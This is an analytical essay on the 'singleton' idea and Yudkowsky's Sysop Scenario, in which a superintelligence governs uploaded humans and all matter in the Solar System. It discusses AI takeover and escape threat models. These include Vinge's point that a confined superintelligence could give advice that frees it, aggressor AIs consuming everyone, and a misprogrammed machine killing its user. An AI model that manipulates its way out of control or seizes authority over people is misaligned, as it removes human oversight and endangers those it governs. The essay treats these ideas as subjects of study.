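# The singleton scenario: uploaded humans under a single administering superintelligence

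## The scenario and the ideas it assumes

The singleton scenario is a speculative far future in which people live as software and one superintelligent system has final authority over what anyone may do with the matter of the Solar System. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the first full description of such an order in which people live as software, and called it the Sysop Scenario.

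A woman is alive on Earth when the scenario begins. A superintelligence has already taken charge of the planet, and it offers her the same choice as everyone else. She can have her mind copied into a computer and receive an equal share of the Solar System, stay on Earth in her body, or stay for now and decide later. She accepts the copy. Her mind now runs on hardware that molecular machines assembled atom by atom, perhaps inside a container a few metres across that also houses trillions of other people. She can do nearly anything she likes with the matter she owns, and she might not notice that anything governs her until she tries to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and gets only an "illegal operation" error message.

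Nearly all of these details come from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long technical essay on how to build a machine that wants to help people. The equal share is one six-billionth because the world's population was then about six billion. The container's size is Yudkowsky's guess at the size of a "polis", a community of minds on a single computer in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. He did not present any of this as a firm forecast. He conceded that the error message sounds like a child's fantasy and that all his speculations might be as wrong as guesses about the present made a million years ago.

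The scenario requires three things to be possible: a machine far more intelligent than any person, a way to run a human mind on a computer, and control over matter fine enough to take a planet apart and build something else from it.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The classic argument that one could arrive quickly comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers call it "the singularity", a term that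 also has several looser uses.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will exist before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", and he counts disasters, a lack of inclination to go on, and active prevention as defeaters.

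He also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which needs only faster hardware. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

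Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but he sees little reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. Speed alone may not add much, however. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. He called faster thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and thought the stronger kind would be profoundly different.

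The step most open to doubt is the one from AI+ to AI++. Good's reasoning implies that each machine can build a better successor, but not how much better. If the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the machines improve forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original. Chalmers illustrates the runaway with a gain of 10% per generation, but he assumes that the gain repeats. Whether it would repeat depends on how much harder design becomes as the designs get better, which can't be deduced from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, as Chalmers himself notes.

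The forecasts attached to the idea have a mixed record at best. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1996, Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. Vinge was more careful and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Chalmers gave human-level machine intelligence somewhat better than even odds of arriving before 2100. Good's and Yudkowsky's misses count against their sense of timing more than against the scenario, which needs superintelligence to arrive eventually but not by any particular date.

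Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often leave out. Vinge thought that keeping such a machine under control was hopeless. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. Yudkowsky shared this worry, so he gave up on the docile tool and tried to work out how to build a machine that people could safely leave in charge, which is why a superintelligence governs in his scenario.

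### Uploading

Whole brain emulation means copying the structure of a particular brain into software that reproduces how it works. An upload is a person, or a copy of a person, who exists as a running emulation. Egan's characters live this way, and Yudkowsky describes them as minds that run on tiny, very fast computers, much as humans today run on nerve cells.

If the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to physical laws, then a sufficiently detailed simulation of those parts should behave roughly as the brain does. Chalmers uses this idea to support the first premise of his argument for superintelligence, since an emulation of an ordinary brain would be a machine of human-level intelligence. So anyone who accepts uploading has also accepted the starting point of the intelligence explosion. The reverse does not hold, because engineers might write an intelligent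 program without learning to scan a brain.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought. The philosopher John Searle objected that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. The scenario assumes that the upload would be conscious and would be the same woman who accepted the offer.

### Control over matter

The third assumption comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the case for molecular nanotechnology. Drexler contrasts it with bulk technology, which ranges from chipped flint to silicon chips and moves atoms in huge groups. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules one at a time and put each where the design requires.

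His main evidence is that living cells already do something like this. A ribosome is a molecular machine that builds proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA. In Drexler's proposed route, engineers first learn to design proteins, then use them as parts for small programmable machines, then use those machines to build tougher ones out of materials such as ceramic or diamond. The last step is the "assembler", a device that can bond atoms into almost any stable pattern and so could build more assemblers.

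Two related devices matter for the scenario, the nanocomputer and the disassembler. Drexler calculated that even a purely mechanical nanocomputer with a billion bytes of storage could fit in a box about the size of a bacterium, which suggests how a few metres of hardware might house a population. A disassembler takes an object apart a few atoms at a time and records what it removes, so that assemblers can build exact copies. Someone might hope to scan a brain that way.

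Microscopic machines that copy themselves could become numerous enough to rebuild a planet. A kilogram of assemblers that kept doubling would equal the mass of the Earth after about 82 doublings, though shortages of energy and raw material, and the difficulty of shedding heat, would slow the process long before then. The potential for such growth explains why writers in this tradition move so easily from machines the size of bacteria to the whole Solar System, and why Drexler warned that with assemblers people could "remake our world or destroy it".

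The ribosome proves that programmable molecular machines can exist, but the claim that a machine could place atoms in nearly any arrangement, in hard materials, at scale, is Drexler's extrapolation from chemistry. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley disputed that claim in an exchange reprinted as an appendix to the twentieth-anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Drexler expected the new technology to spread worldwide within ten to fifty years, but forty years later nobody has built a general assembler.

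Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to close the gap. A mind able to solve the protein folding problem (working out what shape a chain of amino acids will take) could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another turn it into protein, and get its first molecular machines in very little time. That now looks too quick. Biologists have software that predicts the folded shapes of most natural proteins, but it has not led to assemblers. A superintelligence might still do far more with the same knowledge. Yudkowsky also thought a mind well beyond the human level would be enormously powerful even without molecular machines.

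### Which assumptions can go

A singleton as such requires none of the three. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) counts both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons. Either could rule over biological humans if it had good policing and no serious rivals.

Uploads can exist without a singleton. In the fictional example of *Diaspora*, the polises form a loose coalition, with no superintelligence and no authority above them to keep the peace. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a darker version, in which some people upload, make many copies of themselves, and set off an evolutionary process that leads to an outcome most of us would hate. He presents a singleton as the way to control that process, so in his account the uploads come first and their unchecked copying creates the need for a single authority.

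A superintelligence with total control of matter could also leave no people alive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagines a badly programmed machine that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the Solar System into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The capabilities that give the woman her new home would also make this outcome possible, and only the machine's goal differs.

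The assumptions can even conflict. Drexler thought the race toward assemblers would continue whether or not anyone wanted it to, barring worldwide destruction or worldwide controls. Vinge went further, arguing that even governments terrified of superintelligence could not prevent its development, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. A human world government that formed early enough might be the exception, because it would have no rivals. It could be the kind of defeater Chalmers has in mind, in which case there would be a singleton but no intelligence explosion.

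The scenario places uploads in a world governed by a superintelligence that acts as a singleton. An upload's body, surroundings and thoughts are all processes running on hardware, and the superintelligence has final control of all hardware. This puts uploads in a different position from citizens of an ordinary world state, whose bodies go on working whether or not the state approves.

### Where the idea comes from

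The oldest of these ideas dates to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological change approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. According to Vinge, von Neumann was probably still thinking of ordinary progress. Good added the idea of a superhuman machine in 1965, Drexler described machinery for rebuilding matter in 1986, and Vinge's essay brought the word "singularity" to a wider audience in 1993.

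Universities paid little attention, and most of the argument took place online. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Bostrom, to criticise the idea. Thirteen sent comments, and the discussion then moved to the Extropians email list for two weeks. Yudkowsky's text dates from 2001. Bostrom's note on the singleton is dated 2005 and appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006, but according to a footnote, it writes up informal remarks he had published in 2002. The scenario and the general concept therefore came out within about a year of each other. Yudkowsky was describing one particular government, and Bostrom wanted a term broad enough to cover it and many others.

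Neither text settles whether such a world is likely or worth wanting. The first questions are what would make it a singleton and how the governing machine would work. Another is why anyone would put everything under one authority, when a single mistake at the top could ruin all of it. It is also far from clear whether such an order would form, or last if it did. The woman with the laser may be richer and safer than anyone now alive, but it is fair to ask how free she is when she lives by the permission of a system she cannot leave or overrule.

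## What counts as a singleton

Bostrom uses "singleton", the mathematical term for a set with exactly one member, to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's two main powers are to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. His earlier wording, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, was "only one independent decision-making power", which makes it clearer that lesser powers can exist as long as none of them is independent of the top one.

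Both powers are abilities, so an agency has the first if it could put down every rebellion, even if nobody ever rebels, and the second if it could set every tax, even if it levies none. The woman in the opening scenario lives under a singleton even on days when she doesn't think about lasers. Whether an agency is a singleton depends on how a serious challenge to it would end, which a visitor might not be able to tell by looking around.

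### Bostrom's examples

In four of Bostrom's six examples of a singleton, you can point to whoever makes the decisions: a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans, and a "transcending upload", which is an upload that has become superintelligent through enhancement and come to dominate the world. *The Future of Human Evolution* adds a stable alliance of leading powers, where you would have to point to several parties and the agreement that binds them.

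The remaining two examples have nobody in charge. One is convergence, the possibility that all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures will come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense.

The other is a self-enforcing moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. While there are few followers, an outsider loses little by staying out. Once there are enough of them, and they can check who complies, an outsider loses a lot, even one who thinks the code is nonsense. The code could then spread to everyone without a government imposing it. Bostrom adds that it would have to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world, which a universal ban on lying probably wouldn't do.

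An agency ordinarily means something that weighs options and picks one. Nobody does that for the world in either of these examples, so the word has to refer to a pattern in how everyone behaves. The topic entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses this looser sense and defines humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

Convergence is the harder of the two to accept, because people who share values can still fail to act together. In an example from *The Future of Human Evolution*, a million people all want minds that enjoy life to exist in the distant future. Each realises that one person's contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so those minds die out. Agreement also doesn't supply the first power. If a newcomer with different values turned up, somebody would have to organise a defence,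 and any organisation that could reliably win would be a better candidate for the singleton than the shared values.

The moral code is a better candidate because it includes its own enforcement. But suppose half its followers think it permits uploads to copy themselves without limit and the other half think it forbids this. Each half could start treating the other as outsiders. A court could settle the dispute, but the world would then have an ordinary authority at the top.

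### World governments, hegemons and totalitarian states

In Bostrom's account, a world government is only one type of singleton, and some world governments would not qualify. One that could not stop a rebellious province would lack the required power to prevent threats to its supremacy, even if its constitution granted it that authority. A superintelligence that quietly enforced a few conditions could qualify without looking much like a government.

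A hegemon, the strongest of several independent powers, is not a singleton. The United States in 1945 was the only country with atomic bombs, and commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on one of Bostrom's later books, disagreed about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. One thought it could have, by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Whoever is right, the United States was not a singleton, because it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in 1949. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases in a 2008 online debate with Hanson, where he defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to leave somebody with the option of becoming a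 singleton, and pointed out that this doesn't mean they will take it.

Totalitarianism concerns how much of life a state controls. A totalitarian state with well-armed neighbours is not a singleton. Sebastian Hagen, another commenter on KatjaGrace's post, pointed out that how much a singleton uses its power is independent of whether it has that power, so a singleton could leave most of life alone. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki page on the forum that hosted the reading group, a singleton could permit many forms of organisation within strict limits. It also need not support a civilisation. Bostrom's badly programmed calculating machine would therefore count as a singleton even though it had killed everyone.

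Bostrom stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. *The Future of Human Evolution* allows that every singleton is a monolith in the "trivial sense" that it has some procedure for solving its internal coordination problems.

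A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could guarantee security, carry out a few other minimal tasks of government, and otherwise not interfere. Bostrom suggests that it might increase the diversity of its inhabitants if that served its goals. He warns against assuming that it would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to micromanagement just because large human bureaucracies often are. It could also safely permit experiments, since it could still step in later if one of them threatened its constitution.

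*God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in Palladium magazine, argues that a stable singleton would need more inner unity than any mind or state has ever had. Armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities have conflicting practical interests even when they agree on ultimate values, and with no outside enemy to unite them, they would compete and occasionally go to war. If that is true of every possible singleton, none could keep the first power for long, because it could not prevent threats from its own parts.

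But the Palladium essay applies a stricter standard than Bostrom does. His definition allows for squabbling ministries as long as none of them can break away or seize control. Some of the essay's evidence comes from human minds and institutions, whose parts nobody can fully inspect or redesign, so it counts more against a world republic than against a machine that can examine and rewrite itself. The essay also cites mathematical results, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as suggesting that no consistent system of calculation can fully model its own consequences. Such results may limit what a machine could prove about its own future behaviour, but a singleton only has to stay in control, which it could do without proving that it will.

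### Hard cases

Bostrom says that a government ruling the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies in space or alien civilisations within reach. A lot depends on what "independent" means. If two hundred unarmed settlers on Mars ran their own affairs, but Earth could overrule them whenever it liked, Earth's government would still be a singleton. It would not be one if Earth couldn't overrule them because the trip cost too much or the settlers had some way to retaliate.

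A singleton might avoid the problem by controlling what kind of colonists it sends. *The Future of Human Evolution* proposes, in a footnote, giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require their descendants to share the desire, and the checks on this would become stricter as technology improved. An order from Earth would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so distant colonies would be governed mainly by the desires their founders brought with them, and even a dictatorship would start to resemble the self-enforcing moral code.

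Two singletons can exist at once if they are too far apart for either to affect the other, since each is supreme in its own domain. If one became able to threaten the other, the threatened one would stop being a singleton even though nothing about it had changed. A government can't confirm that it is a singleton by examining itself, because a rival it hasn't detected may be on its way.

Rival AIs that merge their goals by treaty are harder to classify. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an equally powerful one wants to fill it with staples. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned binding agreements that the parties enforce by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a similar possibility, in which advanced minds use mind-scanning and motivation-control technology to commit permanently to an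 alliance. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of that kind as a singleton.

The two AIs would therefore form a singleton only if neither could still back out and win. If both rewrite themselves to want a fixed mixture of paperclips and staples, no rival remains. If each keeps its original goal and cooperates only to avoid the losses of a war, they are still two powers under a truce. Inspecting each other's source code is supposed to make the truce permanent, but each AI would have to prove how the other will behave while the other is trying to do the same. Palladium doubts that this can work, for the same mathematical reasons. Monitoring might replace proof, but a monitor strong enough to punish either AI would itself be the highest authority.

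An enforcer might uphold only one rule. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Hagen described an AI that lets human development continue normally but blocks existential catastrophes. Diego Caleiro went further and suggested that a singleton could be able to counter only abrupt changes in evolution. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that such a singleton would not be very important and that he wasn't sure what it would mean.

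Christiano's doubt is reasonable. To uphold a rule against everyone, an enforcer must be able to defeat any coalition that would rather break it, which takes a great deal of general power. Steering evolution is also a broad job. *The Future of Human Evolution* suggests that it might require separate tax codes for different kinds of mind and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. An enforcer that could take control of anything is a singleton even if it chooses to uphold only one rule. A network of devices that could only disable nuclear warheads wouldn't count, because countries would go on taxing their citizens, claiming land and fighting conventional wars.

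The last case is a ruler whom people could remove but never do. Yudkowsky's example, from the debate with Hanson, is a "galactic operating system" whose root account (the login that can change anything on a computer) is controlled by an 80% majority vote. Even if the vote against it never gets past 79%, the operating system can't prevent its own removal, so on its own it lacks the first power. The singleton is the whole arrangement, including the voters, just as the singleton in a world republic is the republic and not its president.

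If the party that could remove the ruler stood outside the arrangement, like a rival fleet that could win a war but never starts one, there would be no singleton, however long the peace lasted. Uploaded voters raise a further problem because they would run on hardware that the operating system controls. If the operating system could ignore or alter the vote without consequence, it would be the singleton, even while it chose to obey the vote.

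### Is the concept too broad?

The term "singleton" describes little about a world. A singleton might have elections, a tyrant, a machine that nobody notices, or no people. This breadth also makes the singleton hypothesis, the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, more likely to come true. Either a shared moral code or a conquest would satisfy the hypothesis, which sets no deadline.

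Hanson made a related complaint in 2008, writing that if Yudkowsky was going to define a winner-take-all technology by its outcome, they would need new terms for the properties of technology that might lead to it. The same applies to "singleton", which describes a possible outcome of history without identifying what would cause it.

Bostrom keeps the concept because all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. These are situations, such as arms races, in which all sides would be better off if they all held back, but each has a reason not to. He thinks intelligent species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from species without it. *The Future of Human Evolution* predicts more specifically that a country that protects enjoyable but unproductive ways of life may lose out to harder-working rivals, while a singleton can protect such ways of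 life indefinitely because it has no outside rivals.

This is a decent reason to keep the word, with two reservations. The shared ability is partly built into the definition, since Bostrom counts a moral code as a singleton only if it produces coordinated behaviour. A singleton may also use the ability in ways that help nobody. For example, the paperclip-making AI could end every arms race by killing everyone who might take part. The prediction about outside competition is more reliable. It applies to a parliament as much as to a dictator, as long as nothing beyond their control can threaten them.

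Other writers have described the desired result without requiring a single agency. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, uses "massive global cooperation" for a state in which no strong sub-groups compete aggressively with one another or with the whole. A world of peaceful countries would fit that description even if nobody could restrain a country that turned aggressive. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that any satisfactory future needs, "if not a singleton", certain stable global properties, such as a guarantee that nobody can torture captive minds in a remote star system.

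That is often the more useful way to think about it. The woman in the scenario can't build a laser, and she probably cares more that her neighbour can't either than about whether the thing stopping him counts as a single agency. But a guarantee that holds everywhere, even against people determined to break it, needs something to maintain it, and most of the plausible candidates are already on Bostrom's list.

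## The Sysop Scenario: one operating system for all matter

Yudkowsky suggested that a "Sysop" could maintain such a guarantee. The term is old computing slang for a system operator, the person with full control of a shared machine. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* defines the Sysop as a superintelligent AI that provides an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System, and describes it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

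### From a friendly AI to a Sysop

The scenario starts with a seed AI, a program designed to understand and improve its own code. If its builders make it friendly, which roughly means that it benefits people and doesn't harm them, and it then improves itself well past the human level, it becomes what Yudkowsky calls the Transition Guide. Its job is to get humanity safely from the present world to whatever follows superintelligence. It doesn't govern anything yet, and it has to decide whether to acquire great power at all. Yudkowsky wanted it to be capable of deciding not to.

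He thought it should go ahead at full speed, but only if power corrupts humans alone. People fear power, he argued, because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and a machine without that ancestry need not share the tendency. Even if that is true, a machine ruler could go bad in other ways. If its builders got its goals slightly wrong, it could do terrible things without any tendency to abuse power, which is why most of his essay is about getting the goals right.

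If the Guide decides to proceed, it first builds nanotechnology by the quickest available route. It then builds the Sysop or becomes the Sysop itself. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines, or with something smaller if physics allows. After the sweep, it makes everyone the offer that the woman in the opening scenario accepts. The Sysop is already governing when she hears her options, so she can refuse the upload but not the Sysop's rule.

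Yudkowsky answered the worry that only the rich would benefit by pointing out that nobody would have to pay, because a friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology would have no use for money. He called the people who stay behind on "Old Earth" "pedestrians", a term he borrowed from an acquaintance. Like pedestrians, they are slow and walk through the rain when they could have taken a car, but nobody may run them over. He thought it fair to leave them the whole planet if the fraction of humanity that stayed was at least as large as the Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. The Earth is about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people out of six billion would have been enough.

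### How it would govern

Programs on an ordinary computer usually use the hardware by sending requests to the operating system, which carries them out unless they would interfere with something the program has no right to access. The Sysop would handle requests to change matter in the same way. The woman could turn her share into a palace or a larger brain, and she could ask the Sysop to make her superintelligent. It would refuse to kill someone for her, to give her more than her share, or to upload and upgrade another person against their will. Yudkowsky meant the invisible interface for people who dislike feeling governed, since they would notice it only when an error message appeared.

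Communities that wanted their own laws could live under "Sysop skins", which are virtual operating systems running on top of the real one. One skin might ban money, and another might give its residents a world with different physics. But if somebody designed a skin that let him create a person and abuse her, the Sysop would step in. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would contain skins, because the idea didn't seem strange enough to him.

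The Sysop would also keep a presence on Old Earth, which he hoped would be "utterly unobtrusive". It would stop anyone from launching a community devoted to torture, absorbing the other people who had stayed, or creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. Preventing the last of these would be the most demanding, because the Sysop would have to know what every computer on Earth was running and which programs could suffer. Residents might never notice this surveillance, though it would be closer than that of any police force in history.

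Alex Bokov, a participant in the online discussions where Yudkowsky developed the idea, proposed using an "Earthweb" instead of a superintelligence as the operating system. The Earthweb, named after a novel by Marc Stiegler, would be a worldwide network of people linked by markets and reputation systems. In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000), Yudkowsky replied that such a network might have brilliant ideas about preventing disaster but would struggle to enforce them. It would need to come up with a plan, invent the technology, and make sure that people used the technology only for the plan, which is hard for a public, worldwide network.

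Bokov answered that the operating system would do the enforcing, whoever gave it orders. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000) that hackers would break into any system that was not itself superintelligent. Programmers couldn't even secure the "sandboxes" meant to contain untrusted Java programs. If such a system had to protect the whole Solar System, he wrote, "the first woodpecker that came along would wind up with root permissions". He added that no group of humans, however kind, was wise enough to hold such power. This was his only argument against a superintelligent enforcer that takes orders from people, since the point about hackers supports making the enforcer superintelligent but doesn't rule out human control of it.

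Eugene Leitl, another participant, asked how a single system could settle disputes between places separated by light-minutes or light-years. Yudkowsky replied in the same thread (2000) that the parts of a distributed mind would no more disagree about their motives than about arithmetic. This addresses rebellion but not timing. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune. If two people on opposite sides of the Solar System claim the same comet within an hour of each other, two loyal parts of the Sysop could each approve a claim before hearing of the other. Fixed property rights would prevent most such clashes, and the Sysop could make people wait in the remaining cases.

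### The repeated-draw argument

Yudkowsky admired *Diaspora* but complained that Egan never explains why freedom, immortality and wealth alone made everyone in its polises peaceful, when a single aggressor could start a war. He also doubted that such a world could arise from the present one.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* imagines a scenario in which every new seed AI becomes the operating system of its own polis, so that people can pick whichever version of friendliness they like. Twelve of the first fourteen AIs are good, and two are "evil solipsists", which do no harm to outsiders. The fifteenth is an aggressor, and the sequence ends when it consumes everyone in the Solar System who isn't already behind the defences of an established superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

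The argument has four premises:

1. If nothing stops them, many groups will launch superintelligences, one after another.
2. Each new superintelligence has some chance of being an aggressor, whatever the earlier ones were like.
3. That chance does not dwindle to nothing as the run goes on.
4. One aggressor is enough for a catastrophe.

If *p* is the chance that any one AI is an aggressor, the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one aggressor is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Yudkowsky gave no value for *p*, but two made-up values illustrate the formula.

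| Number of AIs | At least one aggressor if *p* = 1% | At least one aggressor if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If each AI were ten times safer, the world could launch about ten times as many before reaching the same overall risk, but launching them indefinitely would still be unsafe.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, and they might not be. If all 300 groups copied one design, and that design had a 1% chance of a fault that made every copy an aggressor, the chance of any aggressor would be 1% instead of 95%. The established AIs could also inspect each newcomer before its launch and block the dangerous ones. If the inspections always worked, new AIs could keep launching forever without a catastrophe. But the inspectors would be deciding together which minds may exist, and if they could enforce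 their decisions on everyone, they would be close to the stable alliance that Bostrom counts as a singleton. A world might escape the repeated-draw argument this way without a Sysop, but it would still need some kind of supreme authority.

The value of *p* might also change. If it started at 1% and halved with each new AI, the total chance of an aggressor would never reach 2%, however many AIs were made. If it fell more slowly, to a half of 1% for the second AI, a third of 1% for the third, and so on, an aggressor would be certain to appear eventually, but it would take nearly 10³⁰ AIs for the chance to reach 50%. With independent draws, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run only if the separate chances add up to infinity.

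Yudkowsky had a reason to expect *p* to rise. Elsewhere in the essay, he argues that cheaper computing power reduces the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly, until "any good hacker" might be able to build one. If computing became so abundant that projects gained an advantage by neglecting friendliness, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. This is plausible while humans build the AIs. Once friendly superintelligences exist, they could presumably help design the next ones much better than humans could. *p* could therefore rise for a while and then collapse, so the argument works best as a warning about the early part of the run.

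The premise about a catastrophe depends on whether attack beats defence. Yudkowsky noted that no shield could survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but he conceded that at the limit of achievable technology "it could go either way". His imagined sequence can happen even if defence wins. The established polises survive behind their defences, while the pedestrians of Old Earth outside them would probably die, which is a catastrophe but not the end of humanity. If *p* is 1%, the first aggressor arrives on average with the hundredth AI, by which time anyone willing to join a polis has had 99 chances. If attack beats defence, the polises are also in danger, although the older ones have had time to grow and might destroy the newcomer first.

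Yudkowsky made an earlier, harsher version of the argument in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), against people who wanted to upload, become superintelligent themselves, and trust no one. If a thousand such people fight it out in space, he wrote, each has a 0.1% chance of winning. A trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, but that is three hundred times better. He thought that threats of mutual destruction would not keep the peace between such minds, and that fleeing to the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough to escape them.

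The 30% is a guess, and the 0.1% assumes a thousand equally matched fighters, one survivor and no deals. With three fighters, each would have a 33% chance of surviving, slightly better than the 30% for the Sysop. The comparison therefore supports the Sysop less when the rivals are few or able to cooperate.

### The tortured polis

Perfect defences would stop the wars, but *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* argues that they would create a worse moral problem. It can also be set out in steps:

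1. If defence beats attack at the limit of technology, nobody can break into a well-protected polis.
2. Whoever controls a polis can create conscious minds inside it and do anything to them.
3. Among many independent polises, at least one will have rulers who want to torture the minds they create.
4. Nobody outside will be able to stop them.

Yudkowsky calls such a place a "hell polis". If 1% of 300 polises became hell polises, with a trillion victims each, they would hold three trillion people, or 500 times the world's population in 2001. Copying a single design to every polis helped against aggressors, but it would not reduce the expected number of victims here, because a 1% chance that all 300 become hell polises gives the same expected number as a separate 1% chance for each.

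Together, the two arguments are meant to show that a world of independent polises has no good outcome. If attackers have the advantage, an aggressor conquers everyone, and if defenders have it, nobody can rescue the tortured. But the defenders' advantage could be small enough for a coalition to overcome. Suppose that breaking into a polis takes ten times the resources of its defenders, and that there are a hundred polises of equal size. A single aggressor couldn't conquer another polis, but a coalition of ten or more could break into a hell polis and free its inhabitants.

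The coalition could rescue the victims only if it found out what was happening inside the polis, agreed to act, and got in before the rulers killed them or moved them elsewhere. It would also have to be willing to do this every time. If it could reliably overrule any polis, it would be acting as a supreme authority, just as the inspectors would.

The Sysop removes the problem by running underneath every polis, so that none can be sealed against it. Jim Fehlinger, whose questions Yudkowsky quotes in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), asked whether someone could split off a private universe, alone or with a friend, and leave the Sysop permanently. The Sysop might refuse, because if it let everyone leave, one of them would eventually build a hell polis out of its reach.

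A weakness of the tortured-polis argument is that a Sysop with bad goals could turn the whole Solar System into a hell polis, with nobody left outside to object. With 300 independent polises and a 1% failure rate, it is almost certain that somebody suffers, but very unlikely that everybody does. With one Sysop and the same failure rate, there is a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected share of victims is the same in both cases. A Sysop lowers it only if its builders can make it safer than a typical polis, perhaps because they take more care over a single design or because a superintelligence catches their mistakes. Yudkowsky believed something like this, but it is an engineering claim that neither of his arguments establishes.

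### What he claimed for it

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats the Sysop as a "subgoal", something worth having only for its predicted results. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting one would be gone if neither the repeated draws nor the hell polises were a real danger, or if a Sysop wouldn't help. The programmers only build a friendly AI, which then works out whether people are better off with a Sysop, a coalition of polises or something else. Even without a Sysop, he thought, a few trustworthy AIs with no selfish motives would make the world considerably calmer.

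He lists claims that would make a friendly AI prefer many independent civilisations, including that no single entity can be trusted with power, that relying on a single system is unsafe, and that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises. Another is that it is morally unacceptable to impose any one moral rule on everyone. He calls all of these factual. That seems fair for the claim about relying on a single system, but no experiment could settle the claim about imposing a moral rule. An AI that had to decide it would be making a moral choice on humanity's behalf.

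In *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001), he insisted that the scenario was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He wrote that it was useful for showing that at least one understandable solution to war between superhuman minds exists, so nobody could call the problem unsolvable. His two arguments come much closer to supporting this modest claim than to showing that a Sysop is the best solution.

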